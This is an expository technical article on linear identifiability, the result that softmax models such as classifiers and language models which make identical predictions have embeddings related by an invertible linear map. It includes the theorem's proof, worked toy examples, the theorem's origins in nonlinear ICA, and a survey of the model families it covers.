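# Linear identifiability: when separately trained models learn the same representation up to a linear map

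## What it means for two models to have the same representation

Linear identifiability is a mathematical property of a large family of neural networks, including standard image classifiers and language models such as GPT-3. A network in this family turns its input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation, and computes its predictions from that list in one last linear step. If two such networks make exactly the same predictions on every input, and their vectors are varied enough, then an invertible linear map turns one network's representations into the other's. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved this for the whole family in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, building on work in nonlinear independent component analysis, a branch of statistics concerned with recovering hidden signals from their mixtures.

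Nobody chooses a network's representation by hand. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data produce different representations. Roeder and colleagues trained two small word-prediction models on a billion-word corpus, limiting each representation to two numbers so that they could plot it. The two clouds of points look different, but a single linear map, fitted after training, lays one over the other. If this holds in general, a geometric fact about one model, such as that a certain plane separates English inputs from French ones, has a counterpart in the other. Otherwise, a researcher who studies one trained network learns only about that network.

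### From vectors to probabilities

Take a language model. The input $x$ is the text so far, and the output $y$ is the next token, a word or piece of a word from a vocabulary of $k$ tokens. From $x$ the model computes a vector $f(x)$ of $m$ numbers, the *embedding*. For each token it holds a second vector of the same length, $g(y)$, the *unembedding*. The inner product $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up) is the token's *logit*, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

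$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

Here $f$ is every layer of the network before the last linear one, and $g$ is a table with one row per token. ("Embedding" here means the vector at the output end of a language model, though programmers often use the word for the table at the input end.) In the smallest version of GPT-2, $m$ is 768 and $k$ is about 50,000. Some models also add a fixed number, a bias, to each logit. Roeder and colleagues absorb it by appending a 1 to $f(x)$ and the bias to $g(y)$, and Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) do the same for GPT-J in *All or None*. For an image classifier, the formula is the same, with $x$ an image and $y$ a class.

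A toy case with $m=2$ and $k=3$ shows the ambiguity. Let $f(x)=(1,2)$, and let the unembeddings be $(1,0)$ for "cat", $(0,1)$ for "dog" and $(0,0)$ for "the". The logits are 1, 2 and 0, and the probabilities are about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09.

Adding $(5,5)$ to all three unembeddings raises every logit by 15. This multiplies both the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{15}$, so the probabilities don't change. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this as the translation symmetry of the softmax. Since only differences between unembeddings affect the probabilities, it is convenient to pick one reference token $y_0$ and work with the *shifted unembedding* $g(y)-g(y_0)$.

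The second ambiguity is the important one. A linear map multiplies a vector by a matrix, and the map is invertible if another matrix undoes it. Apply to the embedding the map that adds the second coordinate to the first, which gives $(3,2)$, and change the unembeddings to $(1,-1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. The logits are again 1, 2 and 0. The same trick works with any invertible matrix, as long as the unembeddings undergo the compensating change. Two models $(f,g)$ and $(f',g')$ are *linearly equivalent* if one invertible matrix $A$ satisfies

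$$f(x)=A f'(x),\qquad g(y)-g(y_0)=A^{-\top}\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big)$$

for all $x$ and $y$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose of $A$. Linearly equivalent models always give identical probabilities, so no amount of data on inputs and outputs could tell them apart. The theorem is the converse: under its condition, nothing worse than this can happen.

The *span* of a set of vectors is the set of all vectors you can get by scaling and adding them, and the *rank* of a matrix is the dimension of the span of its columns. In the toy case, the unembeddings span the plane. If "dog" were $(2,0)$, they would span only a line, and the second coordinate of $f(x)$ would not affect any probability. The diversity condition rules out cases like this.

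### Why not compare the weights?

Two networks can have different weights after training and still compute the same function, so comparing weights doesn't reliably test whether the networks are the same. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. A hidden layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, all of which compute the same function.

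Other changes are continuous. A ReLU neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change what later layers receive. Zhao and colleagues explain that the query and key matrices in a transformer's attention heads affect the result only through their product. Inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them therefore leaves the result unchanged.

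The function a network computes can reveal something about its weights. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open region of weight settings where the function determines the weights up to reordering neurons and positive rescaling. But they also construct open regions where other changes to the weights leave the function unchanged, even though no smaller version of the network could compute it. Zhao and colleagues report a crude case of redundancy, in which a single ReLU neuron with weight 0 outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1. The theorem does not establish which kind of region training reaches. There is also no natural way to match up the weights of two networks of different depth.

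A model's weights determine the pair $(f,g)$, and $(f,g)$ determines the probabilities $p$. Both steps are many-to-one. In the first step, swapping neurons changes the weights but not the functions, so we can ignore it by treating $f$ and $g$ as functions, however the network implements them. The second step leaves the question of how much $f$ and $g$ can differ between models with the same $p$. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) makes the same distinction for models that generate data from hidden variables, noting that identifying the generating function need not identify the network's weights.

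### Identifiable up to a class of maps

In classical statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions, so that $p_\theta=p_{\theta'}$ implies $\theta=\theta'$. A normal distribution with mean $a+b$ is not identifiable in $a$ and $b$, because data can determine only their sum. The natural solution is to require only what the data can determine, and to treat two parameter settings as equivalent when the remaining difference is harmless. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of red-green-blue and hue-saturation-value coordinates, which identifiability theory puts in one equivalence class because they describe the same colour.

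A family of models is *identifiable up to a class of maps* $H$ if, whenever two members have the same output distribution, some map $h$ in $H$ relates their representations $f$ and $f'$ by $f(x)=h(f'(x))$ for every input $x$. Identifiability is a stronger claim when $H$ is smaller.

| If $H$ contains | two models with equal probabilities share | and may differ in |
|---|---|---|
| reorderings and sign flips of coordinates | the meaning of each coordinate | its position and sign |
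| rotations and reflections | distances and angles | what any single coordinate means |
| all invertible linear maps | planes, parallel lines, anything a linear classifier can read off | distances, angles, single coordinates |
| all invertible maps | which inputs get different vectors | nearly everything else |

Linear identifiability is in the third row. If a linear classifier with weights $w$ separates two kinds of input using $f'$, then one with weights $A^{-\top}w$ gives exactly the same scores using $f$. Roeder and colleagues wanted to keep this property because the softmax itself draws linear boundaries between outputs. Statements such as "coordinate 17 responds to French" or "these two inputs lie close together" may be true of one representation but not the other.

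### What "the same optimum" requires

All of this begins with "if the probabilities are equal". Why would two separately trained models have equal probabilities?

Training lowers the *cross-entropy*, the average of $-\log p(y\mid x)$ over the tokens that actually came next. Write $P(y\mid x)$ for the true distribution of the next token. For a fixed $x$, the expected cross-entropy splits into two parts. One is the entropy of $P$, the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. The other is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the truth to the model:

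$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,p)=\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not symmetric, so the order of the distributions matters. To compare two models, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) replaces the true distribution with one model's probabilities and averages the divergence over inputs. In the toy case, if "cat" and "dog" each follow half the time and "the" never does, the cross-entropy is 0.9076. Of this, 0.6931 is entropy and 0.2145 is KL divergence, the part that training can still remove.

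Two models reach the same optimum under three idealisations. First, the data are unlimited, so the measured loss is the expected loss. Second, some $f$ and $g$ of dimension $m$ give the true distribution $P$ exactly. Third, training finds the global minimum. Marconato and colleagues explain that both models then have zero KL divergence from $P$, so their distributions equal $P$ and therefore each other.

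Reizinger and colleagues, who work on this theory, count the first and third assumptions among its main gaps. The theory describes models at the global optimum and cannot distinguish a network that converges quickly from one that stalls. For language, though, the second assumption is arguably the least plausible. A fixed $m$ limits which distributions a model can express. Marconato and colleagues add that an exponential is never zero, so a softmax gives every continuation some probability, while some sequences have zero probability in real text. In the toy case, if "the" never follows, the embedding $(t,t)$ brings the loss closer to 0.6931 as $t$ grows, but no finite $t$ reaches that value, so there is no optimum for two runs to share.

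Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, weaken the assumption that the true distribution lies in the model family. They argue that the family only needs to contain a unique distribution closest to the true one, and that it helps if every token has positive probability in every context. They consider this condition trivially true of GPT-type models if any token might come next, an assumption that Marconato and colleagues doubt. It is hard to see how observation could settle the point, given how much strange text people produce.

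Nelson and colleagues hold the unembeddings fixed and look for the best embedding, but training optimizes both. Suppose there are three equally common inputs and three labels, where each input has its own label with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1, and let $m=1$. Expressing this distribution takes two dimensions. No best one-dimensional fit can treat the three labels alike, so renumbering inputs and labels together turns one best fit into another with the same loss but different probabilities. Two training runs that both reach the lowest possible loss could therefore learn different probabilities. It is safer to assume that the model can express the true distribution, although this is a stronger assumption.

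### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

"Identifiable" has a second meaning, and papers on representation learning have often mixed the two. Nelson and colleagues call a model *statistically identifiable* if any two parameter settings that minimise the expected loss give the same representation, up to a map in $H$. They call it *structurally identifiable* if every such setting recovers, up to a map in $H$, some particular hidden variables $u$ that produced the data. For a photograph, $u$ might be the type of object, its position, its colour and the lighting. Both definitions allow an error tolerance $\epsilon$, and identifiability is exact when $\epsilon=0$.

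They trace the first sense to mathematical statistics and the second to econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have generated the observed distribution. That question presupposes that one of the model's structures is the true one.

Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because two representations that each match $u$ up to an invertible map also match each other up to such a map. The converse is false. For example, if several analysts use least squares to fit a straight line to data that follow a curve, they will all get the same slope given unlimited data. The slope is therefore statistically identifiable, even though the line only approximates the curve.

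Linear identifiability of softmax models is statistical in this sense. It requires no account of how the data were generated, which is an advantage for text, where there is no agreed list of true hidden variables to recover. However, two models could share a representation that corresponds to nothing in the world beyond their common predictions. Most of what follows concerns statistical identifiability, and "identifiable" without an adjective refers to this kind.

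## The linear identifiability theorem and its proof

Take two models, $(f,g)$ and $(f',g')$, with the same outputs and the same dimension $m$. Write $\tilde g(y)$ and $\tilde g'(y)$ for their shifted unembeddings, with the same reference output $y_0$ in both. Suppose the first model satisfies the diversity condition: its embeddings span $\mathbb{R}^m$, and so do its shifted unembeddings. If $p(y\mid x)=p'(y\mid x)$ for every $x$ and $y$, then the two models are linearly equivalent, and only one matrix $A$ relates them:

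$$f(x)=A f'(x),\qquad \tilde g(y)=A^{-\top}\tilde g'(y)\qquad\text{for all }x\text{ and }y.$$

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues state the theorem in nearly this form in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026). The version that Roeder and colleagues published at ICML in 2021 requires both models to satisfy the diversity condition. The proof shows why only one of them needs to.

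The theorem does not restrict how either model computes its vectors. As Nielsen and colleagues point out, the two networks can have different architectures and different numbers of hidden layers. For example, one can be a recurrent network and the other a transformer, provided they share a vocabulary and a value of $m$.

### The proof

The proof is short and needs only basic linear algebra. Start with one input $x$ and divide the probability of an output $y$ by the probability of the reference output. The two softmax formulas have the same denominator, so it cancels:

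$$\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y_0)\big)}=\exp\big(f(x)\cdot\tilde g(y)\big).$$

This removes the awkward part of the softmax, the sum that mixes all $k$ outputs together. Now take logarithms. The second model has the same probabilities, so its log ratios are the same too:

$$f(x)\cdot\tilde g(y)=f'(x)\cdot\tilde g'(y)\qquad\text{for all }x\text{ and }y.\tag{1}$$

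Everything else follows from equation (1). It equates two numbers, and a single number can't pin down a vector of length $m$, so we need $m$ such equations. By the diversity condition, there are $m$ outputs $y_1,\dots,y_m$ whose shifted unembeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Let $L$ be the $m\times m$ matrix with columns $\tilde g(y_1),\dots,\tilde g(y_m)$, and let $L'$ be the matrix of the second model's vectors for the same outputs. Stacking the $m$ copies of (1) gives

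$$L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x).\tag{2}$$

The columns of $L$ are independent, so $L$ has an inverse, and

$$f(x)=A f'(x),\qquad A=L^{-\top}L'^\top.\tag{3}$$

The formula for $A$ contains no $x$. It depends only on the unembeddings of $m+1$ outputs, so the same matrix works for every input.

We must also show that $A$ is invertible. Roeder and colleagues assume that $L'$ is invertible as well, so $A$ is too. Nielsen and colleagues instead use the other half of the diversity condition. They pick $m$ inputs whose embeddings in the first model are linearly independent, and make those embeddings the columns of a matrix $N$. Let $N'$ hold the second model's embeddings of the same inputs. By (3), $N=AN'$. A product's rank is at most that of either factor, and $N$ has rank $m$, so $A$ and $N'$ also have rank $m$, and $A$ is invertible.

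This step also shows that the second model is diverse. Its embeddings span the space because $N'$ has rank $m$, and its shifted unembeddings span the space because $L'^\top=L^\top A$ is a product of two invertible matrices. We can see this more directly from the table of log ratios, which has a row for each input and a column for each output. Its entries are the inner products $f(x)\cdot\tilde g(y)$, so it has rank $m$ exactly when both sets of vectors span the space. Two models with equal probabilities have the same table, so among models of dimension $m$, diversity depends only on the predictions.

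It remains to deal with the unembeddings. Substituting (3) into (1) gives

$$f'(x)\cdot\big(A^\top\tilde g(y)-\tilde g'(y)\big)=0\qquad\text{for all }x.$$

The vector in brackets is perpendicular to every embedding of the second model. Those embeddings span the space, so the vector is zero and $A^\top\tilde g(y)=\tilde g'(y)$. Multiplying by $A^{-\top}$ completes the proof. The matrix $A$ is unique because any other matrix that satisfied (3) would agree with it on a set of vectors that spans the space. A different reference output, or a different choice of $y_1,\dots,y_m$, therefore leads to the same $A$.

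### How much the proof uses

The unembeddings of very few tokens determine $A$. In the smallest GPT-2, where $m=768$, 769 tokens are enough. The same matrix must then map the shifted unembeddings of the remaining 49,000 or so tokens from the first model to the second, so $A$ and the first model's values fix the second's. This constraint on the remaining tokens makes the theorem a strong claim, because some matrix always maps 768 independent vectors to any 768 others.

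The argument for (3) handles one input at a time, so it applies to any input for which both models give the same probabilities. Suppose two language models give the same probabilities for English text but not for computer code, and the English embeddings span the space. Then a single matrix relates their embeddings of English, but the theorem does not establish any relation between their embeddings of code.

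The proof also requires the same $m+1$ outputs to be used for every $x$. A language model meets this requirement because it scores the whole vocabulary after every context. But the family that Roeder and colleagues study includes models that score only a sampled set of candidates for each input, and their diversity condition lets the outputs depend on $x$, which makes it slightly too weak. Suppose a model matches photographs to captions, but scores photographs of animals only against animal captions and photographs of buildings only against building captions. You could transform the animal vectors with one matrix and the building vectors with another without changing any probability. Each half of the model would be linearly equivalent to the original, but no single matrix would work for both. To rule this out, the candidate sets have to overlap enough to force both halves to share one matrix.

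The proof inverts $L$. Any invertible $L$ will do in exact arithmetic, but in practice some amplify errors much more than others. Suppose $m=2$ and the two shifted unembeddings are $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.01)$, which are linearly independent but nearly parallel. To recover the second coordinate of $f(x)$ from the logits, you subtract one logit from the other and divide by 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in a logit becomes an error of 1 in the embedding. Roeder and colleagues discuss such nearly singular matrices in the 2021 version of their paper, and suggest sampling other outputs until $L$ is further from singular. This fails if all the unembeddings lie close to one hyperplane, because every choice of $L$ is then nearly singular.

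### Why only shifted unembeddings match

Roeder and colleagues state a simpler result for the unembeddings, that $g(y)=Bg'(y)$ for some invertible matrix $B$, with no shift. This can't be right in general. In the toy case, adding $(5,5)$ to all three unembeddings changed no probability, but it moved the unembedding of "the" from $(0,0)$ to $(5,5)$, and no matrix sends $(0,0)$ to $(5,5)$.

Roeder and colleagues put an extra 1 at the front of each unembedding, so that one larger matrix can both transform the vector and add a constant to it. They correctly derive a linear relation between these longer vectors. The slip comes late in the proof, when they delete a row and a column of the matrix to return to $m$ dimensions. Deleting the column mistakenly drops the constant. This doesn't affect the result for the embeddings.

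Later papers keep the constant. In their 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues compare the log probabilities themselves, without first dividing by a reference output. The softmax denominators of the two models then don't cancel, and they contribute a number for each input that is the same for every $y$. Solving for the unembedding gives

$$g(y)=A^{-\top}g'(y)+b,$$

where one vector $b$ serves for all outputs. Subtracting the same equation for $y_0$ removes $b$ and leaves the relation between shifted unembeddings. Marconato and colleagues write the shift into their definition of linear equivalence from the start.

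The embeddings have no such freedom, because adding a fixed vector $v$ to every $f(x)$ adds $v\cdot g(y)$ to the logit of $y$, and this amount differs from output to output. In the toy case, adding $(1,0)$ to the embeddings raises the logit of "cat" and leaves the others unchanged.

Models with biases are a partial exception. If the last coordinate of $f(x)$ is always 1, to make room for the bias, then the last row of $A$ times any embedding must equal 1, so that row must be $(0,\dots,0,1)$. The other coordinates, usually called the model's features, then agree up to an invertible *affine* map, which is a linear map plus a constant. The 2025 version of the diversity condition accidentally excludes these models, because Nielsen and colleagues require the differences $f(x)-f(x_0)$ to span the space, and the last coordinate of every difference is 0. Their 2026 version requires only that the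 embeddings themselves span it.

### Two models with the same predictions

The toy case can now supply a full example. Keep its three unembeddings, call its context $x_1$, and add two more contexts with embeddings $f(x_2)=(1,-1)$ and $f(x_3)=(3,-2)$. Build a second model with

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad f'(x)=Bf(x),\qquad g'(y)=B^{-\top}g(y).$$

| | First model | Second model |
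|---|---|---|
| embedding of $x_1$ | $(1,2)$ | $(4,2)$ |
| embedding of $x_2$ | $(1,-1)$ | $(1,-1)$ |
| embedding of $x_3$ | $(3,-2)$ | $(4,-2)$ |
| unembedding of "the" | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| unembedding of "cat" | $(1,0)$ | $(0.5,-0.5)$ |
| unembedding of "dog" | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ |

Both models give the same logits for "the", "cat" and "dog", in that order: (0, 1, 2) for $x_1$, (0, 1, −1) for $x_2$ and (0, 3, −2) for $x_3$. For example, the second model's logit for "cat" on $x_1$ is $4\times0.5-2\times0.5=1$.

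The recipe in the proof recovers the map from the unembeddings alone. With "the" as the reference, $L$ is the identity matrix and the columns of $L'$ are $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(0,1)$. So

$$A=L^{-\top}L'^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the inverse of $B$, as it should be.

The two models have quite different geometry. The angle between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is about 108 degrees in the first model (cosine $-1/\sqrt{10}\approx-0.32$) and about 72 degrees in the second (cosine $+0.32$). A researcher who judged similarity by cosine would therefore call the two contexts somewhat opposed in the first model and somewhat alike in the second. The unembeddings of "cat" and "dog" are perpendicular in the first model and 135 degrees apart in the second.

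### What a linear map keeps and what it loses

Lengths and distances change along with the angles. The embedding of $x_1$ doubles in length while that of $x_2$ stays the same. In the first model, $x_1$ is 3 from $x_2$ and 4.47 from $x_3$, so $x_2$ is its nearest neighbour. In the second model, the distances are 4.24 and 4, so $x_3$ is nearer. A search engine that ranks texts by the distance or angle between their embeddings could therefore return different results with two models that make identical predictions.

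The linear map doesn't preserve single coordinates, or neurons, either. The first coordinate of an embedding is the logit of "cat" in the first model, but twice the logit of "cat" plus the logit of "dog" in the second.

Equivalent models share every property you can define using only addition, scaling and the pairing of embeddings with shifted unembeddings. For example, the midpoint of the embeddings of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $(1,0.5)$ in the first model, and $B$ sends it to $(2.5,0.5)$, the midpoint of their embeddings in the second. If the embeddings of four inputs form a parallelogram in one model, they also form one in the other. Dimension is preserved too, so if the embeddings of a set of inputs span a plane in one model, they span a plane in every equivalent one.

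Linear separability carries over to the second model for the same reason. Researchers often test whether a representation contains certain information by training a *linear probe*, a linear classifier applied to the embedding. In the first model, a probe with weights $(1,-1)$ gives $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ the scores −1, 2 and 5, which separates $x_1$ from the other two. In the second model, a probe with weights $(0.5,-1.5)$ gives the same scores.

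This guarantees that an equally good probe exists, but training might not find it. Many training procedures penalise large weights, and the size of the weights depends on the coordinates. Here the two probes have lengths 1.41 and 1.58. With little data and a strong penalty, probes trained on two equivalent models can therefore reach different accuracies.

Whether agreement up to a linear map is enough depends on how the representation is used. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, say it may be enough when the representation feeds a classifier, because the boundaries between classes remain consistent. They describe the remaining freedom as a rotation, but a general linear map can also stretch and shear. They say it is not enough for a method of discovering causes that tests whether individual hidden variables are statistically independent of the observations, because mixing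 the variables together invalidates the test.

Some of the lost geometry can be recovered if both models' coordinates are chosen by the same rule. For instance, you can rescale each model's embeddings so that they vary by the same amount in every direction. Two equivalent models then differ by at most a rotation or reflection, so distances between inputs agree again. But these distances depend on the spread of the dataset used for the rescaling.

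### Where the theorem came from

The algebra of the proof predates its use on language models. In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) wanted to recover independent hidden signals from unknown nonlinear mixtures of them. They assumed that the signals' statistics change over time, for example that each signal is sometimes loud and sometimes quiet. Their method cuts the recording into segments and trains a network with a softmax output to tell which segment a data point comes from.

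They set the weights for the first segment to zero, which makes it the reference output. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the network's log ratio of any segment to the first then equals the true log ratio. In their simplest case, the true log ratio is a constant plus a linear combination of $q(s_1),\dots,q(s_n)$, where $s_i$ is a hidden signal and $q$ is a fixed function, such as $-s^2/2$ when a Gaussian signal changes in volume. This gives two linear expressions for the same log ratios, as in equation (1), but with the true signals in place of the second model. If the volumes change independently enough, the network's last hidden layer equals the vector of $q(s_i)$ up to an invertible linear map plus a constant. The result is structural because it concerns the signals that produced the data.

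Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, replaced the segment number with any extra observed variable $u$, such as a class label or the text that goes with an image. They train a network to tell real pairs of $x$ and $u$ from pairs made by shuffling the values of $u$. Their main theorem is stronger than linear identifiability, because it shows that each hidden signal can be recovered up to an invertible function of that signal alone. This result requires their Assumption of Variability, which states that for $n$ signals, there must be $2n+1$ values of $u$ that affect the signals' distributions in sufficiently different ways.

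Hyvärinen and colleagues show that this assumption always fails for one class of distributions, in which $u$ affects each signal only by multiplying a single fixed function of it. In that case, a linear mixing remains. They call such distributions "in some sense pathological" for their theory and treat them separately. But classifiers and language models normally use a softmax over inner products, which has the same form because $g(y)$ affects the log ratios only by multiplying the coordinates of $f(x)$.

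Roeder and colleagues identify the theorem for this exceptional case as the closest precedent for theirs. The earlier theorem requires a two-way classifier and an invertible map from hidden signals to data, and it gives no corresponding result for the unembeddings. Roeder and colleagues' contribution was to drop the hidden signals and compare two trained models directly, which makes their result statistical instead of structural.

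*ICE-BeeM*, which appeared in the same year and also has Kingma as an author, models the probability of the input given the label, with a density proportional to $\exp(-f(x)\cdot g(y))$. Here the normaliser depends on $y$, so the ratio between two labels at one input leaves a constant, and the embeddings agree up to an affine map. Khemakhem and colleagues place the same condition on the shifted $g(y)$ as in the proof above, but for $f$ they assume that its matrix of derivatives has full rank. This assumption makes sense for continuous inputs such as images, but not for sequences of tokens, because $f$ can't be differentiated with respect to discrete inputs.

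They also show how to remove the linear ambiguity. Suppose that the coordinates of $f(x)$ are never negative, and that every list of non-negative numbers is the embedding of some input. The map between two such models must then carry the non-negative region exactly onto itself, and the only linear maps that do so reorder and rescale the coordinates. Individual neurons therefore keep their meaning. The matrix $B$ in the example is ruled out because it sends the positive quarter of the plane to a narrower wedge. A ReLU just before the last linear layer makes the coordinates non-negative, but filling the whole region is a much stronger condition, and nothing in ordinary training enforces it.

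## Which models the theorem covers

The proof used only one fact about a model: the log ratio between two outputs' probabilities is an inner product. Many kinds of model have this form. To describe them all with one formula, Roeder and colleagues add a *candidate set* $S$, the list of outputs that compete for a given input, and sum over $S$ alone:

$$p(y\mid x,S)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'\in S}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

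$S$ can be the same for every input or a fresh random sample each time.

| Model | $x$ | $y$ | $f(x)$ | $g(y)$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | an image | a class | last hidden layer | weights for that class in the last layer | all classes |
| GPT-style language model | the text so far | the next token | last hidden layer | the token's row in the output table | whole vocabulary |
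| BERT | text with blanks, and the position of one blank | the missing token | final vector at that position | the token's row in the output table | whole vocabulary |
| Contrastive predictive coding | some patches of an image | another patch | a summary of the patches, times a matrix | an encoding of the other patch | the true patch and random others |
| N-pair metric learning | an image | another image | an encoding of the image | the same encoder applied to $y$ | one image of the same class and several of other classes |
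| ICE-BeeM | an image | a label | an encoding of the image | a second network's output for the label | none |

### Classifiers and language models

The theorem applies directly to classifiers and GPT-style models that have at least $m+1$ outputs. Language models easily meet this requirement, but many image classifiers don't.

BERT, a 2018 language model, learns by predicting missing tokens. It predicts each one separately, so multiplying its predicted probabilities only approximates the joint probability of several missing tokens, as Roeder and colleagues note. The approximation doesn't matter here, because the proof concerns one position at a time.

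What does matter is where the two models agree. The training loss scores only the positions chosen for prediction, so two perfectly trained BERTs need to agree only there, and the theorem relates only those vectors. People who use BERT as an encoder usually give it intact text and keep the vectors of ordinary tokens. (The original recipe leaves a few of the chosen tokens in place, which gives some coverage of intact text.)

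### Contrastive learners

A contrastive learner picks the true match for an input from a set that also contains distractors, called *negatives*. In contrastive predictive coding, the input might be the top of a photograph, and the candidates are one patch from the bottom of the same photograph and many patches from other photographs.

Suppose the true match comes from $P(y\mid x)$ and each negative from a fixed distribution $q(y)$. Given the candidates $y_1,\dots,y_N$ in random order, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $y_i$ is the true match:

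$$\frac{P(y_i\mid x)/q(y_i)}{\sum_j P(y_j\mid x)/q(y_j)}$$

Comparing this with the softmax shows what the logit must be at the optimum:

$$f(x)\cdot g(y)=\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{q(y)}+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is any number that depends only on the input. The number of negatives doesn't appear, but their distribution does.

Suppose people caption a photograph "a dog" 60% of the time and "a pug" 20% of the time. If the negatives are captions from the whole dataset, where "a dog" makes up 30% and "a pug" 1%, the ratios are 2 and 20, so "a pug" gets the higher logit. If every caption is equally likely to be a negative, "a dog" gets the higher logit.

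Two contrastive learners therefore share an optimum only if they share both positives and negatives. Even a small change to the positives changes the optimum. For example, Roeder and colleagues randomly altered the brightness and contrast of each patch, which changes $P(y\mid x)$ because brightness becomes a poor clue to the match.

If only $q$ differs between the two models, their log ratios differ by amounts that depend only on $y$. Solving for $f$ as in the proof still gives an affine map, $f(x)=Af'(x)+b$, as long as both models can express their optima. But some training methods use negatives chosen to resemble $x$. Then $q$ depends on $x$ too, and the two models' embeddings need not be related by any affine map.

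Metric learning trains one encoder to give images of the same class similar vectors. In the N-pair version, $g$ is the same function as $f$, which strengthens the theorem. Linear equivalence requires $f(y)-f(y_0)$ to equal both $A\big(f'(y)-f'(y_0)\big)$ and $A^{-\top}\big(f'(y)-f'(y_0)\big)$. Because these differences span the space, $A=A^{-\top}$, so $A$ is a rotation or reflection. Distances and angles between the images' vectors are therefore the same across models. Using one function for both also makes the model less flexible, because the score must stay the same when $x$ and $y$ are swapped.

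### ICE-BeeM

ICE-BeeM predicts the input from the label, so when the inputs are images, its normaliser is an integral over all possible images. That integral is intractable, so Khemakhem and colleagues train the model with denoising score matching, which fits the gradient of the log density.

A condition on the derivatives of $f$ replaces the spanning condition. If the matrix of derivatives has rank $m$ at one image, which requires at least $m$ pixel values, then small changes to that image move $f(x)$ in all $m$ directions. That image and its close neighbours therefore provide enough variety on their own.

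If $m$ exceeds the number of input variables, the derivative condition guarantees only that the rank of $A$ is at least the number of input variables. With a single input $t$, the functions $(t,t^2)$ and $(t,2t)$ both have derivative matrices of rank 1, the highest possible, but the first spans the plane and the second only a line. To make $A$ invertible, Khemakhem and colleagues require the spanning condition for both networks.

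Allowing a large $m$ makes the model more flexible. A universal approximation theorem applies when inputs and labels come from compact sets and the true density is positive. For any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is then some $m$ and some pair of networks for which the modelled density is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one everywhere. Roughly, this works because a sum of enough products $f_i(x)g_i(y)$ can approximate any continuous function of $x$ and $y$. This result does not fit neatly with the identifiability theorem, which applies to models with the same $m$ and exactly equal densities, because the approximation is only within $\varepsilon$ and the required $m$ may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

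A second way to remove the linear ambiguity, besides requiring non-negative coordinates, is to feed the inner product both $f_i(x)$ and $f_i(x)^2$. Both $f_i$ and $f_i^2$ must then be linear combinations of the other model's coordinates and their squares, plus a constant. If $f_i$ mixed two coordinates, $f_i^2$ would contain their product, which no such combination contains. So each coordinate matches exactly one coordinate of the other model, up to scale and a constant. This method needs $2m+1$ suitable labels, and $f$ must take every value in its output space.

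Khemakhem and colleagues trained ICE-BeeM from 20 random starts on each of three image datasets. Its embeddings agreed better between runs than those of an energy model trained without labels. The theory predicts this because the unlabelled model fixes every coordinate of $g$ at 1, so only the sum of the coordinates of $f(x)$ affects the density.

They also trained both models on eight classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and used the embeddings to tell the other two classes apart. Accuracy was 64% for ICE-BeeM and 52% for the model trained without labels, where guessing gives 50%. They attribute the gap to identifiability, but ICE-BeeM also had class labels during training, which could explain much of it.

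### Common design choices

With an output bias, the features agree only up to an affine map. Because of the constant coordinate that carries the bias, the model also needs one more output to satisfy the diversity condition.

GPT-2 uses the same table for input tokens and output tokens. The theorem applies to these *tied* embeddings because the proof doesn't require $f$ and $g$ to have separate weights. Tying is a much weaker constraint than $f=g$ in metric learning. If you transform the table, the layers above it may undo the change, so tying alone doesn't force $A$ to be a rotation.

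Normalisation narrows the class of maps. Most current language models rescale the last hidden vector just before the output table. Root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation gives every vector the same length. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes how the normalised vectors then lie on a sphere and the logits on an ellipsoid.

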